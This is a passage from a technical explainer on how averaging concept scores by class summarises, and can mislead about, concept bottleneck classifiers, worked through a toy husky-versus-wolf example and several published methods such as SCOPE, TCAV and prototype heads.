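One option is to subtract the average over the whole training set from the class average. For huskies, this leaves +0.25 for harness, +0.2 for blue eyes and 0 for snow and fur. Another option is to subtract the average of one other class. Compared with wolves, huskies score +0.5 for harness and +0.4 for blue eyes. The result depends on the class chosen for comparison. If the data also contained malamutes, half of them in harness, the harness would still separate huskies from wolves but not from malamutes.

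Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-QDA*, compare the spread of the values as well as their averages. Their classifier describes the concept scores of each class with a bell curve in many dimensions. For two classes y and z, they measure how well a concept separates them by

separation = ±[(mean in y − mean in z)² + (standard deviation in y − standard deviation in z)²]

and give the result the sign of the difference between the means. In the toy data, harness scores 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41 for huskies against wolves, and blue eyes score 0.16. Snow and fur score zero. The harness gains from the second term because it varies among huskies but not among wolves.

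The means and standard deviations are parameters of this classifier, so the comparison reflects its decisions more closely than a probe's averages would. But the formula compares one concept at a time, while the classifier also uses the correlations between concepts. In a model with a linear head, two classes can differ greatly in a concept that has no effect on the prediction. If the toy model's weight for blue eyes were 0, huskies and wolves would still differ by 0.4 in the concept's average presence, but its average contribution would be 0.

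### Averaging contributions over tissue slides

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* averages contributions to find out what distinguishes two groups of tissue slides. Its method, SCOPE, starts from a network that cuts each slide into small tiles, turns every tile into a vector, and combines the vectors into one for the whole slide. SCOPE approximates the slide's vector by a sum of about 25 concept vectors, chosen from a list of 989 terms that mostly come from the captions of teaching videos. Because the head is linear, the score splits into

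score = Σ (amount of concept in the slide × effect of the concept on the score) + remainder + constant

A slide's profile is the list of products in the sum.

SCOPE's formula averages these profiles over all the slides in a task, from both classes, although a figure caption in the paper describes averaging within each class. SCOPE then assigns concepts with a positive average to one class and those with a negative average to the other. The amounts are never negative, so a concept's effect on the score has the same sign in every slide, and that sign alone determines its class. The amounts affect only how high the concept ranks, and this ranking also depends on slides from the opposite class.

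On the toy data, the formula would give weights of +1.5 for snow, +0.75 for harness, +0.3 for blue eyes and +0.095 for fur. Snow would lead the description of huskies, although it is equally common among wolves, and the description of wolves would be empty because no concept has a negative weight. The problem with fur should be smaller on real slides, because SCOPE subtracts the vector of an average tile before finding concepts, which removes some of what most tissue has in common. But the tiles for that average come from many kinds of cancer, so features that the two classes of a single task share can remain.

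A language model, GPT-5.2, turns each list into one to three sentences. To test these descriptions, SCOPE's developers built a benchmark of seven two-class tasks in six organs, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart. For each of 11 classes, they wrote a reference description from the medical literature, and a pathologist checked it. GPT-5.2 then judged which statements in the generated descriptions were correct (precision) and which features in the reference descriptions they included (recall). The F1 score combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1.

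| How the method assigns concepts | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random concepts | 0.09 |
| Dense: similarity of every tile to every concept | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar concepts per tile | 0.31 |
| Sparse: each tile as a sum of a few concepts | 0.47 |
| SCOPE: the whole slide as a sum of a few concepts | 0.50 |

The dense method did no better than random concepts, within statistical error. A tile resembles many related terms, and the dense method scores all of them highly. This error recurs on every slide, so averaging over more slides doesn't remove it. The sparse methods fit all the concepts jointly to the same vector, so they pick out fewer spurious ones.

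SCOPE's scores ranged from 0.69 for clear-cell kidney cancer to 0.32 for a class that combines two other kidney cancers. Part of the shortfall comes from the vocabulary, since adding the missing terms from the reference descriptions to it raised the average score by five points. The most common error in the generated texts was including a concept that does not belong in the organ.

The same language model wrote and graded the descriptions, which might have inflated the scores, but a pathologist's grades for 47 explanations correlated closely with the automatic ones (0.87). More seriously, the benchmark compares a description with medical knowledge, not with the classifier's computation, so a faithful description of a classifier that relied on an artefact of slide preparation would score badly. Accurate classification doesn't guarantee a good description either. Replacing the vision-language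 model that supplies the vectors reduced the average F1 from 0.50 to 0.27 or 0.22, although the classifiers remained accurate.

### A concept attribution map

A concept attribution map is a grid that shows the average for every pair of class and concept. *ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents such maps for a model that sorts children's brain tumours into four classes. The study used 199 slides and ten concepts. Five of the concepts describe what a pathologist sees, such as dead tissue or misshapen cells, and five are laboratory markers, such as the H3K27M mutation.

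The model represents each concept by 16 numbers instead of one, so the contribution is a sum of gradient times input over all 16:

contribution = |c₁ · ∂score/∂c₁ + c₂ · ∂score/∂c₂ + … + c₁₆ · ∂score/∂c₁₆|

The vertical bars in the formula discard the sign. Wang and colleagues tested the model by cross-validation, which divides the slides into folds and uses each fold in turn as test data. In each fold, they averaged the contributions over the test slides that truly belong to each class, then reported the mean and standard deviation of these averages across folds. A fold has only about 20 test slides, so some classes are missing from some folds, and the mean for a class leaves out the folds where it is missing.

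In the map for high-grade tumours, misshapen cells had the largest value among the visible features (0.41). H3K27M had the largest among the markers (1.54), followed by the protein INI1 (1.50). The 0.41 and 1.54 are not comparable because they refer to scores at different stages of the model. Wang and colleagues restrict comparisons to the concepts of one class or to one concept across classes, within the same map.

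Without signs, contributions from different slides can't cancel, but the map no longer shows whether a concept supports a class or counts against it. It also doesn't show whether the concept was present. INI1 also has a high value for non-glial tumours (1.36). Wang and colleagues interpret this value as evidence from the protein's loss, and the value for high-grade tumours as evidence from its presence. Their interpretation fits medical knowledge, but the averages would look the same if loss were the evidence for high-grade tumours and presence the evidence for non-glial ones.

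H3K27M is a similar case. The paper links its high average to a type of tumour that has the mutation. But in the one high-grade slide the paper examines closely, H3K27M made one of the six largest contributions even though its presence probability was 0.000. The paper also treats the low values for Rosenthal fibres, a feature of certain slow-growing tumours, as learned negative evidence, but a low absolute value means only that the concept had little effect.

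### Counting examples instead of averaging

The TCAV score, an older measure, keeps the sign of each effect and discards its size. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for networks without a concept layer. The user supplies pictures of a concept, such as striped textures. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the network's inner activity on these pictures from its activity on random ones, which gives a direction for "striped". For each example of the class, the sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes with a small step in that direction. Then

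TCAV score = number of examples with positive sensitivity / number of examples in the class

A score near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means that the step would lower the class score almost everywhere.

If the sensitivity is +0.01 for 90 examples and −5 for the other ten, the TCAV score is 0.9, but the average sensitivity is −0.49. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that takes the size of the sensitivities into account.

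The score gives little information about a concept bottleneck model with a linear head, because the model's sensitivity to a concept is the concept's weight. That weight is the same for every example, so the score can only be 0 or 1. In the toy model, all four concepts would score 1 for huskies, including fur, whose weight is 0.1.

Even random pictures produce a direction, which may score high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

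The TCAV score also depends on whether the software differentiates the class score or the training loss. According to *torch concepts.nn.functional.tcav score*, a page in the PyTorch Concepts documentation, the original TCAV code uses the loss. The loss depends on the scores of all the classes, so the two versions can disagree completely. In the two-score variant of the toy model, snow has a weight of −1 for "husky" and −4 for "wolf". More snow lowers the husky score, so the TCAV score based on the class score is 0. But more snow lowers the wolf score further, which reduces the loss for every husky, so counting the examples whose loss falls gives a TCAV score of 1.

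### One binary prototype per class

Instead of summarising a finished classifier, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, build the class description into the head. Each class has a prototype, a list of zeros and ones that states which concepts its examples should have. The distance between an input and a prototype is the sum of the differences between the presence probabilities and the prototype's values:

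distance = |p₁ − prototype₁| + |p₂ − prototype₂| + … + |pₖ − prototypeₖ|

The model chooses the class with the nearest prototype. In the paper's example, the prototype is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the concept values are (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2). The distance between them is 1.4. The seventh concept, which should be absent, contributes the most, 0.5.

Training reduces the distance from each example to its own class's prototype and increases the average distance to the other classes' prototypes. One penalty pushes the values towards 0 or 1, and another keeps the number of ones small. After training, the model rounds each value to 0 or 1, using 0.5 as the threshold.

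This cut-off looks like BAGEL's but has a different effect because the training compares each class with the others. Changing a prototype's value for a concept from 0 to 1 changes its distance to an example from p to 1 − p, a difference of 1 − 2p, where p is the concept's presence in that example. If all classes are equally large and we ignore the penalties, adding up these differences shows that a 1 is better than a 0 whenever the concept's average presence is higher in the class than in the other classes. A concept present in 40% of huskies and no wolves can therefore be part of the husky prototype.

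For the toy data, the husky prototype would contain harness and blue eyes. Snow and fur are equally common in both species, so even a small penalty on each included concept would exclude them, and the wolf prototype would be empty. The harness half of the huskies is closer to the husky prototype (distance 1.65, against 2.45 to the wolf prototype), but the snowy half is closer to the wolf prototype (2.45 against 3.25). A single prototype can't fit both halves, which is a reason to give a class several.

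Zhang and colleagues' head was less accurate than a standard linear head on all three datasets. It correctly classified 76.0% of birds, compared with 76.5% for the linear head; 64.8% of skin lesions, compared with 66.3%; and 99.0% of everyday objects and animals, compared with 99.2%. But it was more accurate than the linear head when they added random errors to the concept values.

Zhang and colleagues describe a prototype as the evidence necessary for a class, but no single concept is strictly necessary, because only the total distance from the prototype counts. Many examples are far from their prototype. When they set a maximum distance that kept about 95% of held-out examples within range of their own class's prototype, 53.3% of the test birds were too far from every prototype to receive a class. A comparable limit for the linear head rejected 29.5%.

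### Which examples count as the class?

An average "over the huskies" can cover all the huskies, all the animals the model classifies as huskies, or only the huskies it classifies correctly. These groups differ whenever the model makes mistakes. The toy model gives wolves in snow a husky score of 0.895, so it classifies them as huskies, but it classifies all the other animals correctly. The table shows the average contributions to the husky score for each group. Fur's average contribution is 0 in all three.

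| Examples in the average | Snow | Harness | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All huskies | 0 | +0.75 | +0.2 |
| All animals classified as huskies | +0.4 | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| Correctly classified huskies | 0 | +0.75 | +0.2 |
| All wolves | 0 | −0.75 | −0.2 |
| All animals classified as wolves | −1.2 | −0.75 | −0.2 |
| Correctly classified wolves | −1.2 | −0.75 | −0.2 |

An average by true label shows how the model treats the members of a class, including those it misclassifies. By this measure, snow appears irrelevant for both species. An average by predicted label shows what the model's decisions for a class have in common. Snow is then the most important concept for both species, and its absence is the main reason the model classifies an animal as a wolf. Someone checking whether the model relies on backgrounds would need the average by predicted label.

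Averaging over only the correct cases shows what successful recognition looks like, but it leaves out the examples where a bad habit causes errors. For huskies, the correct cases don't reveal the problem with snow. Leaving out the errors can also make explanations look better. When Aysel and colleagues looked only at correctly classified images, the share of images that contained the concept with the largest contribution rose from 49.3% to 55.4%.

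BAGEL, TCAV and the maps of Wang and colleagues all select a class's examples by their true label. Aysel and colleagues average concept values over correctly classified test images. SCOPE uses every training slide, whatever its class.

For a misclassified example, researchers also have to choose which class's score to explain. Wang and colleagues explain the score of the true class, even when the model predicted another class. The two-level version of their model had an F1 score of only 0.50 for the tumour type ependymoma. The ependymoma row in the map therefore mixes slides the model classified correctly with slides it assigned to another class.

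The quality of a class description can also depend on where the examples come from. SCOPE's developers took models trained on one collection of slides and, without retraining them, generated new descriptions from another. For the two types of lung cancer, the F1 score stayed at 0.52 for one and rose from 0.49 to 0.58 for the other. It fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for a type of breast cancer and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a type of bowel cancer. The new collection had 1,343 lung slides but only 261 breast and 73 bowel slides, and the developers suggest that so few slides may not show everything the reference descriptions mention.

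## What does a class average hide about the examples in it?

In the toy data, snow has an average presence of 0.5 among huskies, but half of the huskies have a snow probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is correct, but it doesn't show this split. This is one of several kinds of information that averaging loses, even when every concept probability is right.

### A divided class or an unsure model

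Snow and blue eyes both average 0.5 among huskies, but for different reasons. The model is fairly sure whether each photograph shows snow, and some do while others don't. It gives every husky a 0.5 for blue eyes because it can't tell which huskies have them.

The variance of a concept's presence separates the two cases. Suppose we pick a husky at random and write down 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. If p is the presence probability in each photograph, then

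variance of presence = average of p·(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term measures how unsure the model is about single photographs. The second measures how much the photographs differ from one another.

| Concept (huskies) | Average presence | Average of p·(1 − p) | Variance of p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Harness | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Blue eyes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
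| Fur | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |

The total depends only on the average, m. The first term equals m minus the average of p², and the second equals the average of p² minus m², so they add up to m·(1 − m). Two concepts with the same average have the same total, even if their two terms differ. Adding the standard deviation of p for each concept is enough to recover both terms. It is 0.4 for snow and 0 for blue eyes.

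Huskies can differ in eye color even when the standard deviation is 0. If the probabilities are right, half of the huskies have blue eyes. But the model gives every husky the same probability of blue eyes, so eye color can't explain why it scores one husky higher than another. In a hard CBM, every concept value is 0 or 1, so the first term is always 0. An average of 0.5 then always means that half of the photographs have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0, even if the model gave every photograph a probability close to 0.5 before rounding.

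Small subgroups are especially easy to miss. If 4% of huskies wore a red collar and the model detected it with certainty, the average would be 0.04, which would barely show on a bar chart. The average would be the same if the model gave every husky a 4% chance of wearing a collar. The standard deviation would be about 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Which concepts occur together

Snow and harness each average 0.5 among huskies. Suppose that, within a single photograph, the presence of one concept doesn't affect the probability of the other. The chance of finding both is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the snowy half and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the harness half, so 9% of huskies have both, whereas multiplying the class averages would give 25%. Another 9% have neither, and 82% have exactly one.

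The averages only set limits on such figures. Two concepts that each average 0.5 may occur together always, sometimes or never. For example, the model might also have to classify another breed as "husky". In half of that breed's photographs, snow and harness both have a probability of 0.9, and in the other half both have 0.1. Blue eyes and fur have the same values as for huskies. All four averages are then identical to those of the huskies, but snow and harness occur together in 41% of the photographs. The head gives one half of this breed a score of 3.995 and the other half −0.805, so it classifies the second half as wolves. It makes no mistakes on the huskies, so two classes with the same averages can have error rates of 0% and 50%.

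The "average husky", with 0.5 for snow and 0.5 for harness, doesn't resemble any husky in the data. Averages of people's body measurements have a similar problem. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) examined ten measurements of 4,063 members of the US Air Force. None of them was average on all ten, according to *A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design*, which repeated the analysis on newer data 70 years later.

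This can happen even when body measurements don't fall into two groups, simply because there are many of them. If 30% of people counted as average on each of ten unrelated measurements, only about six people in a million would be average on all ten. Real measurements are related, so the true figure should be higher, but the same problem arises for a bird species described by 112 concepts, even if the species has no sub-groups.

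One could record how often each pair of concepts occurs together. For 112 concepts, this takes 6,216 numbers per class, and it still doesn't cover combinations of three or more.

### Contributions that cancel

Averages of contributions can hide even more, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out. Measured relative to the training average, snow's contributions to the husky scores are +1.2 and −1.2, which average to 0. Fur has the same average because it never contributes anything.

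Averaging the sizes of the contributions without their signs distinguishes the two.

| Concept | Huskies, signed mean | Huskies, absolute mean | Wolves, signed mean | Wolves, absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Harness | +0.75 | 1.2 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Blue eyes | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By absolute mean, snow matters as much as the harness for huskies and more than any other concept for wolves. But the absolute mean doesn't show whether a concept supports the class, and absolute means don't add up to the average score.

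If the two means have the same size, the concept always pushes in the same direction. If not, half their sum is the average push towards the class, and half their difference is the average push away from it. For huskies, the harness pushes towards the class by (1.2 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.975 on average and away from it by (1.2 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.225. The push away comes from the huskies without a harness.

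Whether contributions cancel also depends on the baseline. Measured from zero, snow contributes +2.7 in one half of the examples and +0.3 in the other, averaging +1.5. With a linear head and a zero baseline, a concept's contributions all have the same sign as its weight, so they can't cancel. However, fur and other shared concepts then get credit again.

### Cancellation between two classes

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) define signed and absolute means for the choice between two classes. They use integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero for every concept, to divide the margin (the target class's score minus a rival's) among the concepts. They then average each concept's contribution over a set of images, such as all those the model assigns to the target class or only those it tends to confuse with the rival.

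They tested the method on a ResNet50, an ordinary image network without a bottleneck, using classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each target class, an algorithm found ten recurring patterns in the network's inner activity and described each image as a sum of non-negative amounts of these patterns. The patterns served as concepts, with numbers instead of names.

The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Concept 2 came from pictures of beagles, but it strongly favoured the foxhound in the choice between the two breeds. Concept 9 was important for the beagle score but mattered much less for that choice. Several of the important concepts raised both scores, so much of their effect cancelled out in the difference between them. The network confuses beagles less often with Rhodesian ridgebacks, and for that pair more of the beagle concepts clearly favoured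 the beagle.

Visser and colleagues tested their rankings by removing concepts from the network's internal activity and measuring how the margin changed. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing two random concepts did. Their ranking also did better than a standard ranking of concepts by importance to the target class, especially for concepts that favour the rival class.

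In a further test with 12 target classes, the researchers compared how changing concepts affected the margin and broader distinctions, such as dogs versus everything else. For beagles and foxhounds, changing the top two concepts also affected the evidence for "dog". The effect became more specific to the pair as the rival became less similar to the target. The researchers advise caution about the exact sizes of the contributions, because a sum of ten patterns only approximates the network's activity.

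These experiments are good evidence that contributions cancel between two class scores, but they don't test whether contributions cancel between images. The concepts come from the layer before the final scores, and in a ResNet50 the step from that layer to the scores is linear. Since the concept amounts are never negative and the baseline is zero, a concept's contribution to a given margin has the same sign in every image. Its absolute mean is therefore its signed mean without the sign. The two means carry different information if the baseline is an average, as in the toy data, or if the later layers are nonlinear.

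### Misclassified examples

The toy model misclassifies the snowy half of the wolves, which score 0.895, but correctly classifies the other half, which score −1.505. The average wolf score is negative (−0.305), so the model would correctly classify an imaginary wolf with average concept values.

The class profile of wolves is misleading in the same way. Harness contributes −0.75 on average, blue eyes −0.2 and snow 0, which suggests that the model recognises wolves by their lack of a harness and blue eyes. Those two contributions are the same for every wolf and, with the baseline score of 0.645, bring each one to −0.305. Snow then adds or subtracts 1.2, which averages to zero across the class but alone decides whether the model gets each wolf right.

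The average can hide a higher error rate than this. If 60% of the wolves were in snow, the model would misclassify 60% of the class, but the average score would still be −0.065. The average becomes positive only when about 63% of the wolves are in snow. A class's average score therefore doesn't show whether the model classifies most of its members correctly, so a class profile should be reported with an error rate.

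### Averages and nonlinear heads

With a linear head, the score of the average husky equals the average score of the huskies. This isn't always true of a nonlinear head. Suppose the toy head had an extra term, 4·snow·harness, so that a harness counted for more in the snow. The term would be 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 for every husky. Computed from the class averages, it would be 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0. The two values differ because snow and harness rarely occur together, which the averages don't show.

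A nonlinear function of a single variable has the same problem. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, gives an example from biology. At a constant body temperature of 26 °C, a hypothetical animal has a metabolic rate of 4.8 watts per kilogram. If its temperature is 21 °C at night and 31 °C during the day, the average temperature is still 26 °C, but the average metabolic rate is lower, because the curve that relates the two bends downwards around that point. Alternating between 16 °C and 36 °C lowers it further. The mathematical name for this is Jensen's inequality, and an informal one is "the fallacy of the average". Denny also gives an approximation for a function g:

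average of g(x) ≈ g(average of x) + ½ · g″(average of x) · variance of x

Here g″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. It is zero for a straight line, so the two averages are equal.

The rule applies to a classifier that turns its score into a probability. The average wolf score is −0.305, and its sigmoid is 0.424. Wolves in snow have a husky probability of 0.710 and other wolves 0.182, so the average probability is 0.446. The approximation gives 0.451. The gap between 0.424 and 0.446 is small because the sigmoid is almost straight near zero. The gap is larger for the final decision, which jumps from "wolf" to "husky" at a score of zero. The average score gives "wolf", but the model classifies half of the wolves as huskies.

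The knee x-ray models that Koh and colleagues built have a small neural network as their head. Giving this network the average concept values of all knees with a given grade generally won't produce the average grade that the model predicts for those knees. Denny notes that using the output for the average input to approximate the average output can be badly wrong when the inputs vary widely, and recommends computing the function for many individual inputs and averaging the results. This is easy for a classifier because the examples are available.

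### From a class to one of its members

Treating a class average as a fact about a member of the class is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. In the classic example, from the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, but immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where other people were more literate, so comparing states wrongly suggested that immigrants were the more literate group.

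Snow affects how the model classifies every husky in the data, but someone who saw only the averages for huskies might conclude that it has no effect. They might also conclude that a husky has an even chance of wearing a harness. This is reasonable if nothing else is known about the husky, but once the model has processed the photograph, the probability is 0.9 or 0.1.

Class averages can also hide how concepts are related within a class. Among the huskies, the photographs with a high probability of snow are exactly those with a low probability of a harness. Comparing the class averages for huskies and wolves suggests instead that harnesses and snow are unrelated, because snow averages 0.5 in both classes and only huskies wear harnesses.

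### When the mix of sub-groups changes

An average over a divided class also depends on the size of each sub-group. The table shows the average contributions for huskies as the share in the snowy sub-group changes, with the same model and baseline throughout.

| Share of huskies in the snowy half | Snow | Harness | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.72 | +1.47 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.75 | +0.2 |
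| 80% | +0.72 | +0.03 | +0.2 |

In the first row, the harness dominates and snow counts against "husky". In the last, snow is the main evidence and the harness hardly matters. Someone comparing a profile from summer photographs with one from winter photographs might think the model had changed, although it would treat any given husky the same way in both seasons. The average husky score wouldn't show the shift, because it is 1.595 for both halves.

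*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from research on language models. To find out what a model's layers do, researchers sometimes disturb its early or late layers and compare the damage to its predictions on two kinds of text, such as maths solutions and encyclopedia articles. For each set of layers, they can subtract the damage on the articles from the damage on the maths. If the result is larger for the early layers, those layers may appear to specialise in maths. In the three models that Li and colleagues analysed most closely, the early-layer result was larger by 0.025 to 0.043.

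However, whitespace made up 8% to 10% of what the models had to predict in the maths solutions, but less than 3% in the articles. The difference was between 0.52 and 0.82 for whitespace alone, and negative for words, numbers and punctuation. With the models unchanged, the overall difference became negative in all three when Li and colleagues left out whitespace, and in two of the three when they gave both kinds of text the mix of whitespace, words, numbers and punctuation found in the encyclopedia.

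Other sub-groups can even affect the explanation of a single example, if its contributions are measured from an average over the data. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) studied this with SHAP, a popular attribution method that replaces unknown values with values drawn from the whole dataset. It used two datasets, each with three invented groups of patients described by two body measurements. In the first dataset, the same formula linked the measurements to the outcome in every group. In the second, the third group followed a different formula. For a patient at the centre of the first group, the model behaved the same way in both datasets, but SHAP gave the second measurement a positive contribution in the first dataset and a negative one in the second.

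This happened with both trained networks and the exact formulas, so training errors did not cause it. The model also differed for the third group, so the change in the mix of examples was not the only factor. With a linear head, though, a change in the mix is enough, because it moves the training average.

### Variation that disappears before training

In the cases so far, the model's outputs varied between examples, and averaging then removed that variation. In CUB, the most widely used bird dataset, the variation is lost earlier, in the concept labels. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. They didn't do this for the knee x-rays, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

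In the toy data, if 60% of the huskies belonged to the snowy half, 58% of all huskies would have snow in the picture and 42% would wear a harness. A majority vote would then give every husky the label "snow" and none the label "harness". Both decisions would be wrong for a photograph of a husky in harness on bare ground. To reproduce these labels, a concept detector would have to recognise the husky and report snow whether or not the picture contained any. Its snow probabilities would then be close to 1 for the whole class, and even their standard deviation would be too small to reveal the two halves.

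Saralajew and colleagues examined where the voted bird labels conflict with the original ones. In 64% to 65% of these cases, the person who labelled the photograph saw the concept but the voted label marked it as absent. In the rest, the voted label marked a concept as present that the person did not see, for instance because the bird's legs were hidden. The original labels agree with the voted labels only about 82% of the time, but a CBM trained on the voted labels agreed with them 94.8% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can exceed 82% by this much only if it predicts what is typical of the species instead of what is visible.

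Class averages are least accurate for rare variants. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes black terns, most of which have black underparts in the photographs, while a minority have white ones. A model trained on labels set by majority vote within each species classified the white variants correctly when it wrongly predicted black underparts. If it predicted white, it could get the species wrong, so a person who corrected the concept from black to white could make the classification worse. The paper gives a hypothetical example of the same problem in a model that predicts people's occupations. If most physicians in the data were white, the model might recognise an Asian person as a physician only if it first predicted that the person was white.

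Researchers keep using the vote because it greatly reduces classification errors, as the same paper found. Its experiments with artificial data also showed that errors increase when members of a class have more varied concepts. Saralajew and colleagues' CBMs identified 72.6% of birds correctly with voted labels and 58.2% with the original ones. Some of this gain comes from removing real labelling mistakes. But the vote also gives each species its own fixed list of concepts, so a model that recognises the species in some other way can fill in the whole list. Koh and colleagues warn that their results for correcting bird concepts by hand are optimistic, because they assume that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

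### The case for averages

Despite these losses, an average is the right summary for some purposes, because with a linear head it explains the mean score of a class exactly. The average husky has concept values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95, and the head gives it a score of 1.595, which is also the mean score of all huskies. For wolves, both numbers are −0.305. The class profile fully accounts for the difference between a class's mean score and the baseline score. The averages also fully explain why huskies score 1.9 points higher than wolves on average. The harness accounts for 1.5 points of that difference, blue eyes for 0.4, and snow and fur for none. Snow's zero is correct for this comparison of means, although it is misleading as a description of individual animals.

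Averages are also stable. The snow contribution of a randomly chosen husky is either +1.2 or −1.2, so an explanation based on one husky could have either sign. The average over 100 random huskies has a standard error of only 0.12. Choosing a "typical" photograph by eye is no safer, because it would represent one half of the huskies and show nothing about the other half.

Class averages are also compact. The usual version of CUB has 11,788 photographs and 112 concepts, or about 1.3 million concept values. Averaging by class reduces these to 22,400 numbers for the 200 species, and the averages for one species fit on a page. Adding the standard deviations only doubles the count. The average loses almost no information when the members of a class hardly differ, as with the fur of huskies. If they differ more, one can split the class into sub-groups and average within each.

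A class average can help find examples that a classifier gets wrong. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) take 16 training images per class, represent each as a list of numbers from an image network, and average the lists into one prototype. When a vision-language model assigns a new image to a class, they compare the image with that class's prototype and lower their confidence in the prediction if the similarity is low. Across 17 datasets, this separated correct from incorrect predictions better than existing confidence measures. Using the prototypes to classify images also raised accuracy, by 5.65% on average. The numbers in these prototypes don't stand for named concepts, so they don't explain the classes.

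The same check works on the toy data. We can measure how far an animal is from the husky averages by adding up the differences over the four concepts. Every husky is 0.8 away, although none of them resembles the average. The wolves in snow, which the model classifies as huskies, are 1.3 away, so a limit of 1 would flag all of these wolves and none of the huskies.

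## Does an average concept probability measure how common the concept is?

Averaging concept probabilities loses information even when they are all correct. When they are inaccurate, the average can also misstate how common the concept is. Suppose a snow detector outputs 1 for 60% of photographs with snow, 0 for 60% of photographs without snow, and 0.5 for the rest. It is never outright wrong, but its average is 0.8 on photographs with snow and 0.2 on photographs without.

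Now suppose that 5% of the red foxes in a dataset and 95% of the arctic foxes stand in snow. The class averages are

red foxes: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23

arctic foxes: 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

Someone who read these averages as frequencies would think that almost a quarter of the red foxes stand in snow, when only one in twenty does. In general, if the detector averages a on images with the concept and b on images without it, then

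class average = b + (a − b) · share of images with the concept

The average equals the share in every class only if a is 1 and b is 0. For this detector, the average always stays between 0.2 and 0.8, and it equals the share only when the share is 50%. The formula also holds for a hard CBM, where a is the fraction of present concepts that the model detects and b is its false alarm rate.

Relative to the true share, the error is largest for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and its detector averages 0.9 with it and 0.05 without it, the class average is almost 0.06, six times the true share. The average still ranks classes correctly for a single concept if a and b are the same in each class, but it may misrank different concepts within a class. Suppose that 30% of the red foxes wear a collar, and that the collar detector averages 0.6 with a collar and 0.02 without. The average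 for collars is then 0.19, lower than for snow, although collars are six times as common. Such errors are also consistent with the poor result of SCOPE's dense method, which scored every tile against every concept.

### Correcting the average

Solving the formula for the share gives a correction:

share = (class average − b) / (a − b) = (class average − 0.2) / 0.6

This turns 0.23 back into 0.05 and 0.77 into 0.95. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

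The correction assumes that the detector behaves the same way in every class. Suppose many red foxes are photographed in front of pale walls, which the detector partly confuses with snow, so it averages 0.3 on red fox images without snow instead of 0.2. The class average is then 0.325, and the corrected share is 21% instead of the true 5%. Sometimes the correction fails visibly. A class average of 0.15 would give a share of −8%, so either a and b don't fit that class or the sample is too small.

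Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies random error. With 1,000 red foxes, the average of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.009, which the correction raises to 0.015. If the 0.8 and the 0.2 were each estimated from 200 labelled photographs, their sampling error raises the total standard error to about 0.03. The data would then be consistent with any share from zero to about 11%. Labelling 200 red foxes by hand and counting the snowy ones would give a standard error of 0.015 without any assumption about the detector.

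The correction is for estimating what the photographs contain. It doesn't belong in an explanation of the model's scores, because a soft head multiplies its weights by the uncorrected values. If the snow values for red fox photographs average 0.23, the class profile should use 0.23.

### Calibration over a dataset and within a class

A detector is calibrated if, among the images it gives a probability p, a fraction p have the concept. The snow detector is calibrated on a dataset with equal numbers of red and arctic foxes, but not within either species, as the table shows.

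| Detector's value | Red foxes with snow | Arctic foxes with snow | All foxes with snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A value of 0.5 is right for a fox of unknown species, but it is far too high for an unclear photograph of a red fox and far too low for one of an arctic fox. The two errors cancel over the whole dataset, so a calibration test that pools the classes can't detect them.

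A class average is right whenever the detector's errors cancel within that class. A detector that gave every red fox photograph a 0.05 probability of snow would have the right average, but it couldn't tell which photographs were snowy. A correct class average is therefore poor evidence that the detector responds to the concept.

Published calibration figures combine all the classes. Park reports the expected calibration error, which sorts a concept's predictions into bins by size, compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of images that have the concept, and averages the gaps. The table gives this error in percentage points, averaged over the concepts.

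| Model | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | 2.38 | 5.02 | 4.16 |
| Hard CBM | 2.42 | 5.17 | 4.16 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector for each concept) | 3.13 | 7.51 | 6.96 |
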